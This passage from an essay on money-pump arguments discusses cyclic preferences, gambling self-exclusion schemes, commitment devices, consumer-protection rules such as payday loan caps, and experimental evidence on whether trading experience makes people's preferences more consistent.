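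Thornley objects that *Why Not Subagents* considers only one way of deciding with incomplete preferences. Its committee is myopic, comparing each offer only with what it currently holds. A committee that looked ahead could approve both fruit swaps as a package and collect the cent, without agreeing on how many apples an orange is worth. Looking ahead is enough in the fruit example. In the coin example, members who look ahead can see that they should agree, but they still need a way to hold the loser to the agreement.

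### Safe without being consistent

The economists Robin Cubitt and Robert Sugden (2001) examined how much consistency an agent needs. They defined two requirements for how an agent behaves in a series of trades. Invulnerability means, roughly, that no such series can work as a money pump on the agent. Maximal opportunism requires the agent to take up its opportunities for gain, which rules out the trivial solution of never trading. They proved that behaviour can meet both requirements without satisfying any of the standard consistency conditions.

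A simple policy, which isn't their construction, shows how an agent might avoid losses and still collect free money. The agent lists every final result it could reach and crosses out any that is the same as another but with less money. It then picks whichever of the rest it likes and makes the trades that lead there. In the upfront pump, the candidate's list contains A, A minus $20, B and C. The candidate crosses out A minus $20 and may pick any of the others. If the dean had added a free $20 to A, the candidate would have crossed out plain A instead. The policy still lets the candidate choose A over B, B over C, and C over A when only two are available. The traveller who preferred Paris to Rome when Paris was certain, and Rome to Paris in the raffle, can follow it too.

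The policy protects the agent only from offers it knows about at the start. If the dean offers one swap each week without warning, the list never has more than two results, and the candidate loses $60 as before. The agent must also be resolute, carrying out its choice even when a later offer tempts it.

Cubitt and Sugden identified two further conditions that do lead to consistency. A maximally opportunist agent that meets both chooses as if it had a complete and transitive ranking. It also obeys the sure-thing principle, which is closely related to independence. Under this principle, a choice between two options shouldn't depend on what happens in cases where both give the same result. Anyone arguing that agents ought to be consistent must therefore also defend the further conditions, because being opportunist and immune to money pumps isn't enough.

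## Do binding exits, commitment devices and consumer protection work better?

People who can't rely on their resolve or memory may want outside help, such as a lock they can't open or a law restricting what sellers may offer. The closest real equivalent of a binding exit is gambling self-exclusion, in which people bar themselves from a market whose sellers know a lot about them.

### Barring yourself from online gambling

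Britain's national self-exclusion scheme, GAMSTOP, is free and covers every online gambling company with a UK licence. Anyone can register for six months, one year or five years. Leaving is deliberately difficult. GAMSTOP's *My exclusion has expired. How do I remove it?* says the organisation won't lift an exclusion early. When the period ends, the exclusion continues for another seven years unless the person signs in, requests a code and phones between 10am and 8pm. They then have to wait 24 hours. GAMSTOP's *I have removed my exclusion. Why can't I gamble?* warns that some companies may still keep their own block in place. Even after the period has ended, someone who decides at midnight to bet has to wait at least 34 hours.

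A not-for-profit organisation runs GAMSTOP, so the sellers, unlike the dean, don't set the price of withdrawing.

In July 2026, Gamstop (2026) reported that 614,738 people were excluded, more than half of them for five years. Over seven in ten new registrants were men, and nearly a third were under 25. Younger users were more likely to choose a six-month exclusion. In an earlier survey summarised by Gamstop (2024), 55 per cent of users said they had registered to stop gambling online altogether, and 51 per cent said they wanted to spend less on it.

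During the 2026 World Cup, registrations also typically fell while England were playing and rose afterwards, especially on the next working day. People seem readiest to bar themselves just after the temptation has passed, when doing so can only prevent bets on later matches.

Most users who answer surveys are pleased with the results. Gamstop Group's review of 2024 describes an Ipsos survey in which 75 per cent of users said they no longer gambled online. More than one in four still reported a very negative effect on their finances or mental health. Ipsos sent the survey to 175,000 users and less than 3 per cent (4,651) replied. People who had gone back to gambling may have been less willing to answer. People also tend to register when their gambling is at its worst, so some would have cut down anyway.

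GamCare's *TalkBanStop Evaluation Report* (2026) has a similar weakness. It concludes that the combination of GAMSTOP, blocking software and GamCare's own support is working, but its evidence on behaviour comes largely from users' own views of what has changed.

### Getting round the exclusion

GAMSTOP doesn't cover unlicensed sites, and 8 per cent of the people in the Ipsos survey had used one. Sweden has a similar national scheme. In *Multi-operator Self-exclusion as a Harm Reduction Measure in Problem Gambling*, Håkansson and Åkesson (2022) studied 85 people seeking treatment there and found that 68 per cent of those who had excluded themselves had carried on gambling at unlicensed sites. The two figures describe different groups, because people who seek treatment are mostly those for whom exclusion wasn't enough, and the British survey probably missed many such people.

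Longer exclusions don't guarantee that people stop either. *Self-exclusion from gambling* cites a survey of people who had barred themselves for life. After an average of six years, only 13 per cent hadn't gambled at all since signing up, though this is a strict measure because a single bet counts as a failure.

The Gambling Commission's *Illegal online gambling* (2025) reports interviews with people who gambled on illegal sites, including some who had registered with GAMSTOP. These people mostly found the sites by searching for ones "not on GAMSTOP", and they reported a lot of targeted advertising on social media. The study was too small to show how common this is, but it suggests a drawback of withdrawing from only part of a market. Licensed companies respect the exclusion, so a person who relapses is left with sellers willing to break the law.

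Focus Gaming News' *UK Gamstop self-exclusion scheme* reports that users also told Ipsos the scheme blocked their access to gambling but not the urge to gamble. Similarly, the candidate who signs a no-change clause would still prefer C to A, and would still be vulnerable to a dean at another university.

### What account records show

Account records are better evidence than surveys because they don't depend on what people remember or admit. In *Self-Exclusion among Online Poker Gamblers*, Luquiens, Dugravot and colleagues (2019) compared 4,887 people who had excluded themselves from a French poker site with 4,451 players of the same age and gender who had held accounts for equally long. They followed the self-excluded players for an average of 614 days.

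| Average over four weeks | Before the exclusion | A year after it ended | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-excluders' losses | €398.50 | €32.30 | 92% |
| Other players' losses | €12.90 | €4.20 | 67% |
| Self-excluders' playing time | 32.8 hours | 6.3 hours | 81% |
| Other players' playing time | 3.5 hours | 1.3 hours | 63% |

Once they were free to return, the self-excluders cut back more than the other players. But they had been losing about thirty times as much, so they had more room to cut back. When Luquiens and colleagues looked only at players who had lost more than €170 in four weeks, they found no significant effect on losses. Heavy losers who hadn't excluded themselves had also cut back sharply. This comparison is fairer but less precise, since it includes only 79 players who hadn't excluded themselves. Among those who had played the longest hours, exclusion did reduce playing time.

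Short exclusions seem to work less well than long ones. At one British online casino, 75 per cent of players who had shut themselves out for up to 38 days came back, and they then bet about as much as similar players who had never left. Fewer than 1 per cent of those who had chosen between three months and a year came back. People who choose a year are probably more determined to stop, so the length of the exclusion may not explain the whole difference. Some players may also have moved to another casino.

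Randomised trials avoid this problem because they assign the treatment at random. *Gambling Harm-Minimisation Tools and Their Impact on Gambling Behaviour* (Riley, Oakes and Lawn, 2024) describes a trial of a seven-day exclusion, which reduced cravings but didn't change how much people gambled in the short term. Because the exclusion was so short, the trial is weak evidence about the effects of a five-year one.

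A gambler can also keep the account but stop the sellers from getting in touch, which is like asking the dean to stop phoning while remaining free to phone him. *Free bets are not free* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which people who continued to receive direct marketing placed 23 per cent more bets and spent 39 per cent more than those who opted out, so opting out cut spending by about 28 per cent. This is the best evidence here that partial withdrawal works.

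### Why someone would pay for fewer choices

In *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1955), the economist Robert Strotz explained why an extra option can hurt an agent whose preferences change over time. In the standard theory it can't, because the agent can always ignore the option. An agent that foresees a change in its preferences can either bind itself to its present plan or choose the best plan among those it will actually follow.

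Suppose a student has what economists call present bias and, like Laibson's Naif, gives only half weight to anything later than today. On Monday her friends will invite her out. Going would be worth $60 to her that evening, but it would leave her unprepared for an exam on Friday, and on Friday she would count that as a $100 loss.

| When she decides | Value of the evening | Cost of the exam | What she wants |
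|---|---|---|---|
| Sunday | $30 | $50 | Stay at home |
| Monday | $60 | $50 | Go out |

On Sunday she would pay up to $20 for something that made it impossible to go out, provided she knew she would change her mind. If she was naive, she would pay nothing, because she would expect to stay at home anyway.

Nava Ashraf, Dean Karlan and Wesley Yin tested whether real people want this kind of restriction in *Tying Odysseus to the Mast* (2006). They worked with a Philippine bank to offer a new savings account to a randomly chosen group of its customers. Customers couldn't withdraw their money until they reached a date or an amount they had chosen, and they earned no extra interest. A customer with consistent preferences would have had little reason to accept, but 28 per cent did. Women whose survey answers suggested present bias were more likely to open an account.

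After a year, savings at the bank had grown by 81 percentage points more among customers offered the account than in the control group. That average includes people who turned it down, so the effect on those who opened an account was probably larger. But the figure covers only savings at this bank, and some of that money might otherwise have been saved elsewhere.

### Buying a commitment that is too weak

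Instead of a lock, the student could use a fine as her commitment device, promising to pay it on Friday if she goes out on Monday. On Monday, going out will be ahead by $10 and she will give the fine only half weight, so the fine has to be more than $20 to keep her at home.

Suppose she sets the smallest fine she thinks will work, because an emergency might force her to break her promise. Her choice then depends on how well she predicts what she will prefer on Monday.

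| Weight she expects to give Friday | Fine she sets | What she does on Monday | Fine paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (correct) | $21 | Stays at home | Nothing |
| 55% | $10 | Goes out | $10 |
| 65% | None | Goes out | Nothing |

The student who is slightly too optimistic does worst. She knows she has a problem and buys a commitment, but it fails because she underestimates the problem. The most naive student makes the same mistake on Monday but doesn't also pay for a commitment.

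Anett John found something similar in *When Commitment Fails* (2020), a field experiment with low-income bank customers in the Philippines. Customers could open an account that committed them to regular deposits, and chose their own savings plan and the penalty for breaking it. On average, the offer greatly increased savings at the bank, but 55 per cent of those who took up the contract defaulted and paid the penalty. People whose answers suggested that they were present-biased and knew it were less likely to sign up, and less likely to default. John suggests that the penalties were too low to overcome many customers' self-control problems, and that the most self-aware customers realised this and stayed away.

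Some of the defaults may have had other causes, such as a lost job or an illness, but the result makes it hard to treat demand for a commitment as proof that it helps. The account that Ashraf and her colleagues studied was safer in this respect because it locked the money away, so nobody had to guess how large a fine would be enough. GAMSTOP also blocks access instead of imposing a fine, although the customer still has to choose how long the block lasts.

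Many people who could use a commitment don't ask for one. Gambling sites let customers limit their deposits. This is close to the limit on total losses that would protect the candidate from repeated laps with the dean. Riley and colleagues cite an analysis of almost 50,000 players in which only 1.31 per cent used such a limit. In another study, reminders raised the share who set one from 0.08 to 0.71 per cent. Heavy gamblers who set limits reduced their spending more than those who didn't, though they may already have wanted to cut back. Some players also exceed the limits they set.

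### Protection that needs no foresight

Someone else can impose an exit on an agent that doesn't see the need for one. Swiss casinos must bar people they believe are gambling beyond their means, and the ban applies at every casino in the country. Riley and colleagues cite a follow-up eight years after exclusion that linked imposed and voluntary bans to similar reductions in gambling. A ban may therefore help even a person who doesn't want it.

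It is hard to find someone to impose the exclusion. In one set of records that Riley and colleagues discuss, third parties were responsible for only 1 per cent of exclusions. A casino that bars a heavy gambler loses a good customer, and the dean would be unlikely to ban the candidate from his office.

A cooling-off period leaves the decision to the customer but allows time for a change of mind. Many British banks let customers block gambling payments on their cards. Gamstop says most of these banks wait 48 or 72 hours after a customer switches the block off before allowing gambling payments again. A customer who switches it off to bet on that day's match therefore can't use the card in time. The block can fail if a gambling company uses the wrong merchant code, since the bank won't recognise the payment as gambling.

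Other cooling-off periods come after the purchase. In Britain, for example, buyers have 14 days to cancel most online purchases of goods. A period like this suits preferences that reverse quickly. Suppose the worker who pays $5 on Monday to avoid Friday's late shift could cancel the swap for a refund until Friday morning. She would get her late shift back and keep the $10 she would otherwise have lost, without having to predict on Monday that her preference would change.

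The candidate with cyclic preferences gets less out of a right to cancel. After each swap they prefer the new contract to the old one, so they don't want to undo it. But if all three swaps fell within the same 14 days, they could cancel all three at the end, leaving them with contract A and their $60. The dean could prevent this by waiting 14 days between offers.

A right to cancel also helps only those who use it. The gym members who waited more than two months after their last visit to end their contracts could have stopped paying much sooner. For people like them, what happens if they do nothing matters more than the right to cancel.

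### How firms respond to defaults

A default is the option people get if they don't choose. Governments and employers use defaults to help people who put off decisions, for instance by enrolling staff in a pension unless they opt out. Spiegler (2014), in *On the Equilibrium Effects of Nudging*, argues that such measures can have the opposite of the intended effect once firms adjust their prices and contracts.

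In his models, two firms compete for customers who stick with the default whenever they find the offers hard to compare. Under an "opt-in" rule, the default is to buy nothing. Under an "opt-out" rule, every customer starts with one of the firms, as they would if their contracts renewed automatically. The table shows how much customers benefit from competition, as a share of the most they could benefit. The opt-in column assumes that a few customers start with a firm, because some of the models otherwise give no single prediction.

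| Why offers are hard to compare | Opt-in | Opt-out |
|---|---|---|
| Firms quote prices in different units | 50% | 50% |
| Firms can hide prices behind jargon | Almost 100% | 25% |
| One product is better in some ways and worse in others | About 33% | 50% |

In the first case, automatic enrolment brings in more customers, but firms raise prices because fewer people will leave, and the two effects cancel out exactly.

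In the second case, firms under opt-in get almost no customers unless people can compare prices, so they write clearly and compete hard. Under opt-out, they already have customers who will stay if confused, so jargon becomes profitable. Spiegler thinks this supports the intuition that a ban on automatic renewal can make prices clearer and lower. But in the third case opt-out does better, because under opt-in most people face a difficult choice and end up buying nothing.

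A regulator needs to know why customers don't switch before it chooses the default. The models are theoretical, and their percentages aren't estimates for any real market.

### When better information makes things worse

Regulators can also require firms to tell customers what a product is likely to cost them. Spiegler shows how this can harm a naive customer whose preferences change after she signs up. Suppose she is choosing a phone service that costs the firm $25 a unit to provide. Today she wants only a small amount and considers any more a waste of money. Once she has the phone she will want much more, but she doesn't expect to.

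| | Before disclosure | After disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Payment to the customer for signing up | $25 | Nothing |
| Price per unit | $50 | $25 |
| Units she uses | 1 | 3 |
| What she pays overall | $25 | $75 |

Before disclosure, the firms attract her with a signing bonus and earn the money back through a high price per unit. The regulator then makes each firm state its average price per unit, based on how much earlier customers used. She picks the firm with the lowest average price, and competition brings the price down to cost. The high price had limited her use, so she now uses three times as much and is $50 worse off by the standards she had when she signed up.

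The firms make no profit in either case. Spiegler says that after disclosure they compete for "the wrong self". This result depends on the regulator making firms tell the consumer only the average price per unit. If they also had to show the likely total bill, she might see that she would spend $75 and look for a contract that limited her use.

In another of his models, customers can pay attention to only one feature of a product. If they all look at the same feature, firms compete on it and neglect the other. If a disclosure rule makes the hidden feature equally visible, each customer still looks at only one, chosen at random. Competition weakens, and the average quality of the products falls by half. The gap between how good the products look and how good they are also shrinks, so a regulator that measured only how misleading the offers were would think the rule had worked.

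### Capping the price of payday loans

Spiegler concludes that regulators have to choose between protecting customers and leaving them free to sign the contracts they want. A price cap puts protection first by making some contracts illegal, even if the customer wants them. It works even if the customer has never heard of it.

In January 2015, the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates lenders in Britain, capped the cost of payday loans. These are small, expensive loans that borrowers typically expect to repay within weeks. The rules have three parts:

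- Interest and fees can't exceed 0.8 per cent of the amount borrowed per day.
- Charges for missing a payment can't exceed £15.
- The total cost can't exceed the amount borrowed.

Someone who borrows £100 for 30 days therefore pays at most £24 in charges, and can never owe more than £200. The second limit, on total cost, targets much the same danger as Heidhues and Kőszegi's proposed ban on large penalties for small delays. A £100 loan that was free for a month and then cost an extra £200 would break the rules. The limit also makes it harder for lenders to lower one charge and raise another.

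When the Financial Conduct Authority reviewed the cap in 2017, it estimated that 760,000 borrowers were saving a total of £150 million a year, or about £200 each. Debt charities were seeing far fewer clients with problems linked to payday loans. Lenders had responded mainly by turning down more applicants who were unlikely to be able to repay. The regulator had predicted in 2014 that about 70,000 people, or 7 per cent of borrowers, might lose access to payday loans. In 2017 it found no evidence that people who were refused loans had turned to illegal moneylenders.

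Some of the improvement may have come from other rules, such as the limits on how often lenders could extend a loan, which came into force in 2014. Comparing the market before and after the cap can't fully separate the cap's effects from those of the other rules.

Whether the people who lost access were worse off depends on how the loans would have affected them. *How Do Payday Loans Affect Borrowers?* (John Gathergood, Benedict Guttman-Kenney and Stefan Hunt, 2019) uses British loan applications from before the cap. Lenders approved or refused applicants largely by credit score, so people just above the cut-off got loans while very similar people just below it didn't. Those who got loans later missed more debt repayments and were more likely to exceed their overdraft limits. The comparison doesn't cover borrowers with much better scores, whom the loans may have helped. But a cap is most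 likely to exclude people near the cut-off, since a lender that earns less from each loan will usually start by refusing the riskiest applicants it used to accept.

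## Should the agent make its preferences consistent instead?

Self-exclusion schemes and price caps limit the damage that inconsistent preferences can do, but they don't change the preferences. A candidate who has signed the no-change clause still has cyclic preferences, and wouldn't need the clause if they gave up one of those preferences. Whether they should give one up depends on the drawbacks of doing so, and on whether there is anything wrong with cyclic preferences that never lose the agent any money.

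### If the defence works, is anything still wrong?

Gustafsson thinks cyclic preferences are irrational even in an agent who never meets an exploiter. His argument has two main premises. The first is that it is irrational to knowingly pay an exploiter for something you could have kept for free by refusing all his offers. The second is that preferences that force an agent to act irrationally in some possible situation are irrational in every situation. In the upfront pump, cyclic preferences make the candidate pay $20 to keep contract A. Since the pump is a possible situation, it follows that the candidate's preferences are irrational wherever the candidate works.

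Gustafsson defends the second premise by denying that anyone can be rational by luck. Suppose two candidates have the same cyclic preferences, but one works for the corrupt dean and the other for an honest one. Only the first loses money, but it would be odd to call the second more rational, since each would act like the other if they changed places. On this view, withdrawing from trade, like moving to the honest dean's university, may save the candidate money but doesn't improve their preferences.

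A puzzle that Hájek takes from Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne shows that the first premise has to be narrow. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and lets Eve take as many as she likes. If she takes infinitely many, she has to leave the Garden, which she considers worse than having no apple. For each piece, she does better to take it, whatever she does about the others. But if she takes them all, she loses the Garden. There is nothing wrong with liking apples and wanting to stay in the Garden, so a bad result from a series of attractive choices can't by itself prove that the preferences behind them are irrational.

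Gustafsson accepts this. He says that giving an exploiter something for nothing is worrying in a different way from merely ending up worse off than one could have been. A sceptic may wonder why whether someone else gets the $20 should matter to the candidate's rationality, and Gustafsson's answer is closer to an intuition than an argument.

Schick drew the opposite conclusion from the dean's original scheme. He thought a deal's value can depend on earlier deals, so he saw nothing irrational in a candidate who has cyclic preferences, notices the pattern and stops. If he is right, someone can have cyclic preferences without having to pay, so the pump doesn't reveal a fault in those preferences. His argument works less well against the upfront pump, which appeared more than thirty years later. There the candidate pays at the first offer, when no earlier deal could have changed what A is worth.

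Hájek raises a different doubt, about whether the mere possibility of a loss gives an agent a reason to change its preferences. You can only die painfully in Venice if you go there, but that isn't a reason to cancel a holiday unless such a death is likely enough. Similarly, the mere possibility of being exploited doesn't give an agent a reason to change its preferences when there are no scheming bookmakers around.

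Gustafsson could agree with all of that. He says he isn't trying to show that acyclic preferences are useful, or that cyclic ones are likely to have bad effects. So even if he is right, an agent that has found a reliable way to avoid exploiters may have irrational preferences and no practical reason to change them.

### A pump without a trader

If exploitation only reveals an existing fault, we should be able to describe the fault without mentioning an exploiter. Levy (2014), in *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic*, quotes the philosopher David Lewis doing this for Dutch books. Like Hájek, Lewis thought that exploiters were rare and easy to refuse. In his view, the bettor's real fault is holding two contradictory opinions about the value of the same transaction. For example, the horse-race bettor values a single bet that pays a dollar if Red or Blue wins at 70 cents, but values the same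 payoff at 80 cents when it is split into two bets.

In 2013 Gustafsson proposed a similar argument for cyclic preferences. The dean puts all three contracts on the desk and tells the candidate to take one. Whichever they take, they prefer one of the others. Philosophers call this the synchronic money pump because everything happens at once. It is close to Davidson and colleagues' original complaint about Mr. S. Nobody charges a fee or makes a second offer, so the candidate can't solve the problem by refusing to trade.

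Levy replies that the argument assumes the candidate's preferences between two contracts also determine what they want when all three are available. They might prefer C to A when those are the only options, but not when B is also available.

His example comes from the philosopher John Broome. Maurice would rather visit Rome than go mountaineering, and would rather stay at home than visit Rome. But he would rather go mountaineering than stay at home, because staying at home when he could be climbing seems cowardly. These preferences form a cycle. Yet if he can choose among all three, he may happily go to Rome, which seems cultured and not cowardly.

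One could answer that Maurice's preferences were never cyclic, because staying at home as a coward and staying at home with a clear conscience are different options. Levy grants this but, like Gustafsson in his reply to Schick, doesn't think that distinguishing options in this way can explain away every cycle. In some cases the agent must regard C as the same option whether the alternative was A or B.

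Levy argues that even this agent can escape. It may see C the same way in both pairs but differently when A and B are both available, and so choose A without regret. Or it could pick one of the three at random. The standard objections to the dean's scheme therefore apply here too. The agent is rarely in a situation where it is bound to be dissatisfied, and it can get out of one without changing its preferences. Levy concludes that neither kind of pump shows that cyclic preferences are irrational.

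Levy's last step is hard to accept in the candidate's case. If the value of C is the same whether the alternative is A or B, it is unclear why it should change when both are available. Levy shows only that nothing rules this out. The upfront pump also avoids his objection, because the dean offers one contract at a time and the candidate compares the results in pairs. A candidate who would be content to take A when offered all three contracts at once could still pay $20 to keep A.

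Even a successful argument against cyclic preferences would leave much of the case for consistency unproved, because Cubitt and Sugden's agents can trade safely without consistent preferences.

### Can anyone withdraw completely?

The philosopher Frank Ramsey, whose *Truth and Probability* (1926) introduced the Dutch book argument, thought that "all our lives we are in a sense betting". Someone who walks to the station is betting that a train will run, and would decline the bet and stay at home if they doubted it enough. A person who refuses to deal with bookmakers still has to act on beliefs about trains, since staying at home is also a bet.

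Suppose a hermit grows his own food and trades with nobody. His crop takes 100 hours to grow, and a frost that would destroy it comes at most once each autumn. He thinks there is a 40 per cent chance of frost in September and a 40 per cent chance in October, but only a 70 per cent chance of frost in one month or the other. He is making the same mistake as the horse-race bettor. He will work up to 40 hours to protect the crop in September and up to 40 hours to protect it in October, but no more than 70 hours to protect it in both months.

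A temporary cover takes the hermit 38 hours to put up and lasts a month. A permanent one takes 72 hours. By his estimates, each temporary cover is worth the effort and the permanent one isn't, so he puts up two temporary covers and spends 76 hours on protection he could have had for 72. He loses those four hours even though he trades with no one. Ramsey thought the underlying problem with such an agent was that its choices would depend on the form in which the options came, and the hermit's choice does depend on whether the same protection comes as one job or two.

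The obvious reply is that nobody arranges the frost or the timber to exploit the hermit. The two temporary covers seem to leave him four hours better off, so he would choose the permanent one if it took less than 66 hours. If it took more than 76, the temporary covers really would be better. He therefore makes the wrong choice only when the permanent cover takes between 66 and 76 hours. A trader who knew the hermit's beliefs and could set that time would make it 67 hours, but in nature it could be anything.

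Ramsey is therefore right that no agent can avoid every such loss by leaving the market, and the hermit would save some work if he corrected his estimates. But the losses an agent still suffers after leaving are likely to be irregular, like the candidate's losses from random job offers, and nobody is trying to repeat them.

### Does trading cure inconsistency?

An agent that stays in the market might become more consistent without trying to. Economists have tested this mainly with a pattern called preference reversal, in which people choose one gamble over another but put a higher price on the other. Suppose someone can choose between a 90 per cent chance of $4 and a 20 per cent chance of $18, each worth $3.60 on average. She chooses the safer gamble, but prices it at $3.50 and the long shot at $5.

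A trader can sell the agent the long shot for $5, let her swap it for the safer gamble, which she prefers, and then buy that from her for $3.50. She now has no gamble and is $1.50 poorer, and the trader can repeat the trades.

Chu and Chu (1990), in *The Subsidence of Preference Reversals in Simplified and Marketlike Experimental Settings*, put subjects with preference reversals through money-pump trades, and the reversals subsided after a few rounds. Reversals have also faded in some auctions without money pumps. People reversed in the first round, but by the fifth their bids generally agreed with their choices.

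Todd Cherry, Thomas Crocker and Jason Shogren asked in *Rationality Spillovers* (2003) whether people who learn to avoid reversals in one set of decisions also avoid them in others. Their subjects made two sets of choices side by side. A trader profited from any reversal in the first set, while the second was hypothetical and nobody exploited reversals in it. Reversals became less common in both. The subjects mostly adjusted by lowering the price they put on the long shot, and kept choosing the same gamble.

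This is encouraging for an agent that makes many similar decisions and quickly sees the result of each. The candidate in the dean's office is in a worse position to learn, because at one job offer a year, five rounds would take five years, and each job would differ from the last in many ways. The experiments also used small gambles, where a subject can lower a price by a dollar without giving up anything they care about.

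### Sports cards, mugs and chocolate

In *Does Market Experience Eliminate Market Anomalies?* (2003), John List studied people with years of real trading experience. At a sports-card show, he gave each of 148 people one of two pieces of baseball memorabilia, then asked whether they wanted to swap it for the other. He assigned the pieces at random, so about half of the people should have received the one they liked less and wanted to swap.

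| Group | Number of people | Share who swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Professional dealers | 74 | 45% |
| Collectors who made six or more trades a month | 30 | 47% |
| Collectors who made fewer trades | 44 | 7% |

The less experienced collectors tended to keep whatever List had given them. This is the endowment effect, the tendency to value something more because one already has it. The experienced collectors behaved almost exactly like the dealers.

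People who are less attached to their possessions may trade more, so the table doesn't prove that practice made the difference. To address this, List arranged for some collectors to get extra trading experience in a 2011 follow-up, and they too became more willing to swap.

Experience in one market seems to carry over to another only when a person has a lot of it. When List repeated the test with mugs and chocolate bars in 2004, again at a sports-card market, the endowment effect was weaker only among people who made eleven or more card trades a month. Even professional dealers keep some anomalies. In another of List's experiments, people bidding on one bundle at a time, dealers included, offered more for ten good cards than others offered for the same ten plus three worn ones.

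The inexperienced collectors were already withdrawing from trade, and they missed swaps that would have suited them. Experience made them trade more, which is good for people with consistent preferences but could be dangerous for someone with cyclic ones. A candidate who won't move for a gain of less than $150 is safe from the dean. If ten years of practice removed this reluctance but left the cycle in place, the candidate would start paying the dean's fees.

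### Correcting preferences or bending them

People become more consistent in a market, but this doesn't show that they have found out what they want. *Do anomalies disappear in repeated markets?* (Loomes, Starmer and Sugden, 2003) sets out two possible explanations. Traders may gradually learn to act on consistent preferences they had all along, or their preferences may move towards whatever prices they see, which Loomes and colleagues call shaping. If ten people bid between $2 and $9 for a mug and then learn that it sold for $5, their next bids may be closer together because each has thought harder about the mug, or because each has taken $5 as a hint.

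Isoni, Brooks and colleagues (2016), in *Do markets reveal preferences or shape them?*, tried to separate the effect of such hints from market discipline, in which people learn from prices that their bids were mistakes and so have a reason to correct them. They used auctions designed to encourage people to bid what they thought an item was worth, and varied either the price subjects expected or the price feedback they saw. Both changes affected how much subjects valued the items and the resulting prices.

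An agent could therefore become consistent by adopting market prices as its own values. Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec showed in 2003 that a consistent set of values can still be arbitrary. They asked students to write down the last two digits of their social security numbers, and then to say how much they would pay for various goods. Students with the highest numbers offered about $56 on average for a cordless keyboard, and those with the lowest offered about $16. Nearly all the students still valued the keyboard above a less attractive trackball, so their values were consistent with each other even though a meaningless number had set their level. The researchers also found that the effect of such numbers persisted in repeated markets.

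A student who offers $56 for both reasons and never changes the offer is hard to money-pump, but may well be overpaying. A trader who controls the prices an agent sees could also steer its preferences, even if they are consistent.

Repeated trading also reduces some inconsistencies more than others. A later experiment, reported in *Preference reversals and disparities between willingness to pay and willingness to accept* (Loomes, Starmer and Sugden, 2010), confirmed that the gap between people's buying and selling prices shrinks in repeated markets, but preference reversals didn't fade in the same way. Loomes and colleagues take this as a reason to doubt that repeated markets generally reveal consistent preferences, even among the traders whose bids determine the price.

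*Market experience eliminates some anomalies* (Braga, Humphrey and Starmer, 2009) reports two experiments with repeated auctions. Some exposure to the market eliminated the usual reversals, but further exposure produced the opposite kind, in which people choose the long shot and put a higher price on the safer gamble. Bidders strongly tended to lower their bids after a bad result, and there was little sign that they were copying earlier prices.

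This habit can make one person's preferences consistent and another's inconsistent. In an invented example, two bidders each price the safer gamble at $3.50 and the long shot at $5. After paying for several long shots that win nothing, both cut their price for the long shot to $3.

| | Gamble they would choose | Long shot priced at $5 | Long shot priced at $3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First bidder | Safer gamble | Inconsistent | Consistent |
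| Second bidder | Long shot | Consistent | Inconsistent |

Both bidders are reacting to losses, not checking whether their prices match their choices. For some people the price moves through the range that is consistent with their choices, and for others it moves out of that range. An experiment that stopped while prices were in the range would overstate how well markets teach people to be consistent. The auctions in which reversals had faded by the fifth round don't show whether the reversals would have returned later.

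Practice can reduce some inconsistencies, particularly when a person loses money on them quickly and visibly. But it doesn't reliably produce consistent preferences, or preferences that the agent would endorse on reflection. An agent that wants those will have to work on them deliberately.

### Choosing which preference to give up

Suppose the candidate decides to break the cycle. Changing any one of the three preferences would do it, and each change leads to a different job. To see what is at stake, let *f* be the yearly value to the candidate of being a full professor instead of an associate, and let *a* be the value of being an associate instead of an assistant. Their three preferences then imply that

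*f* > $500, *a* > $500, and *f* + *a* < $1,000

These can't all be true. The candidate has to decide which is false, and so how much a step in rank is worth.

| Preference given up | New ranking | Contract chosen | What this says about rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| C over A | A, B, C | Full professor, $5,000 | Both steps together are worth more than $1,000 |
| A over B | B, C, A | Associate, $5,500 | The step to full professor is worth less than $500 |
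| B over C | C, A, B | Assistant, $6,000 | The step to associate is worth less than $500 |

All three rankings are consistent and protect the candidate from the dean, so the candidate needs some other reason to choose one, such as what they would do with the extra money or how much they mind being the junior person in meetings.

Making preferences consistent too hastily can cost an agent more than being money-pumped. Suppose careful thought would have shown the candidate that each step is worth $600. Contract A would then be worth $200 a year more to them than contract C. If they break the cycle by quickly settling on C, they lose that much every year, which is more than the dean would collect in three trips around the cycle.

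The worker with two shifts has a harder decision because, as Bernheim and Rangel argue, her choices alone don't show which day's preferences to trust.

### The work of checking

An agent also has to find its inconsistencies before it can fix them. If it has a strict preference between every two options, it only needs to look for cycles of three, because any longer cycle contains one. That still leaves many pairs to compare, 4,950 for a hundred options and 499,500 for a thousand. At ten seconds a comparison, a thousand options would take about 35 working weeks.

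An agent can avoid most of this by giving each option a single score and always choosing the option with the higher score. Scoring a thousand options at ten seconds each takes less than three hours, and preferences based on scores can't form a cycle. But scoring a job is much harder than comparing it with one other job, because the score has to fit a scale that covers every other job too. An agent that hurries will get the scores wrong, even though its preferences will be consistent.

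Beliefs are even harder to make consistent than preferences. Hájek points out that the Dutch book argument uses an ideal of rationality suited to agents who know every logical truth, not to humans. The laws of probability require an agent to give every such truth a probability of 1. Suppose someone is halfway through a sudoku and is 90 per cent confident that the top left square is a 7. If the clues do imply a 7, and she sells a bet that pays $1 if the square is a 7 for 90 cents, she is certain to lose 10 cents. To be sure of pricing the bet correctly, she would have to finish the puzzle. An agent that wanted fully consistent beliefs would have to solve every logical problem in the same way.

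Hájek asks whether someone like her is inconsistent at all, or has just failed to work something out. Either way, working it out would take time, and she can avoid the 10-cent loss much more easily by not betting on sudokus. Withdrawal is sometimes sensible when an inconsistency would take too long to fix.

### What a repair might throw away

Giving each option a single score can also erase something the agent cares about. If Maurice gives staying at home one fixed score, he has to give up one of his preferences. He might stay at home when he could have gone mountaineering and feel like a coward, or go to Rome when he would rather have stayed at home.

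Maurice does better to describe his options more fully. Gustafsson suggests that he may reasonably care about being a coward, and not about which alternative he turned down. This gives him four outcomes to rank. From best to worst, they are staying at home without cowardice, Rome, mountaineering, and staying at home as a coward. The ranking is consistent, and he hasn't given up anything.

We can also test the new description. Suppose nobody could think Maurice a coward for staying at home, because he climbed the same mountain last week. If he now prefers to stay at home, cowardice was the missing consideration. If he would still rather go mountaineering, his preferences are cyclic even under the new description.

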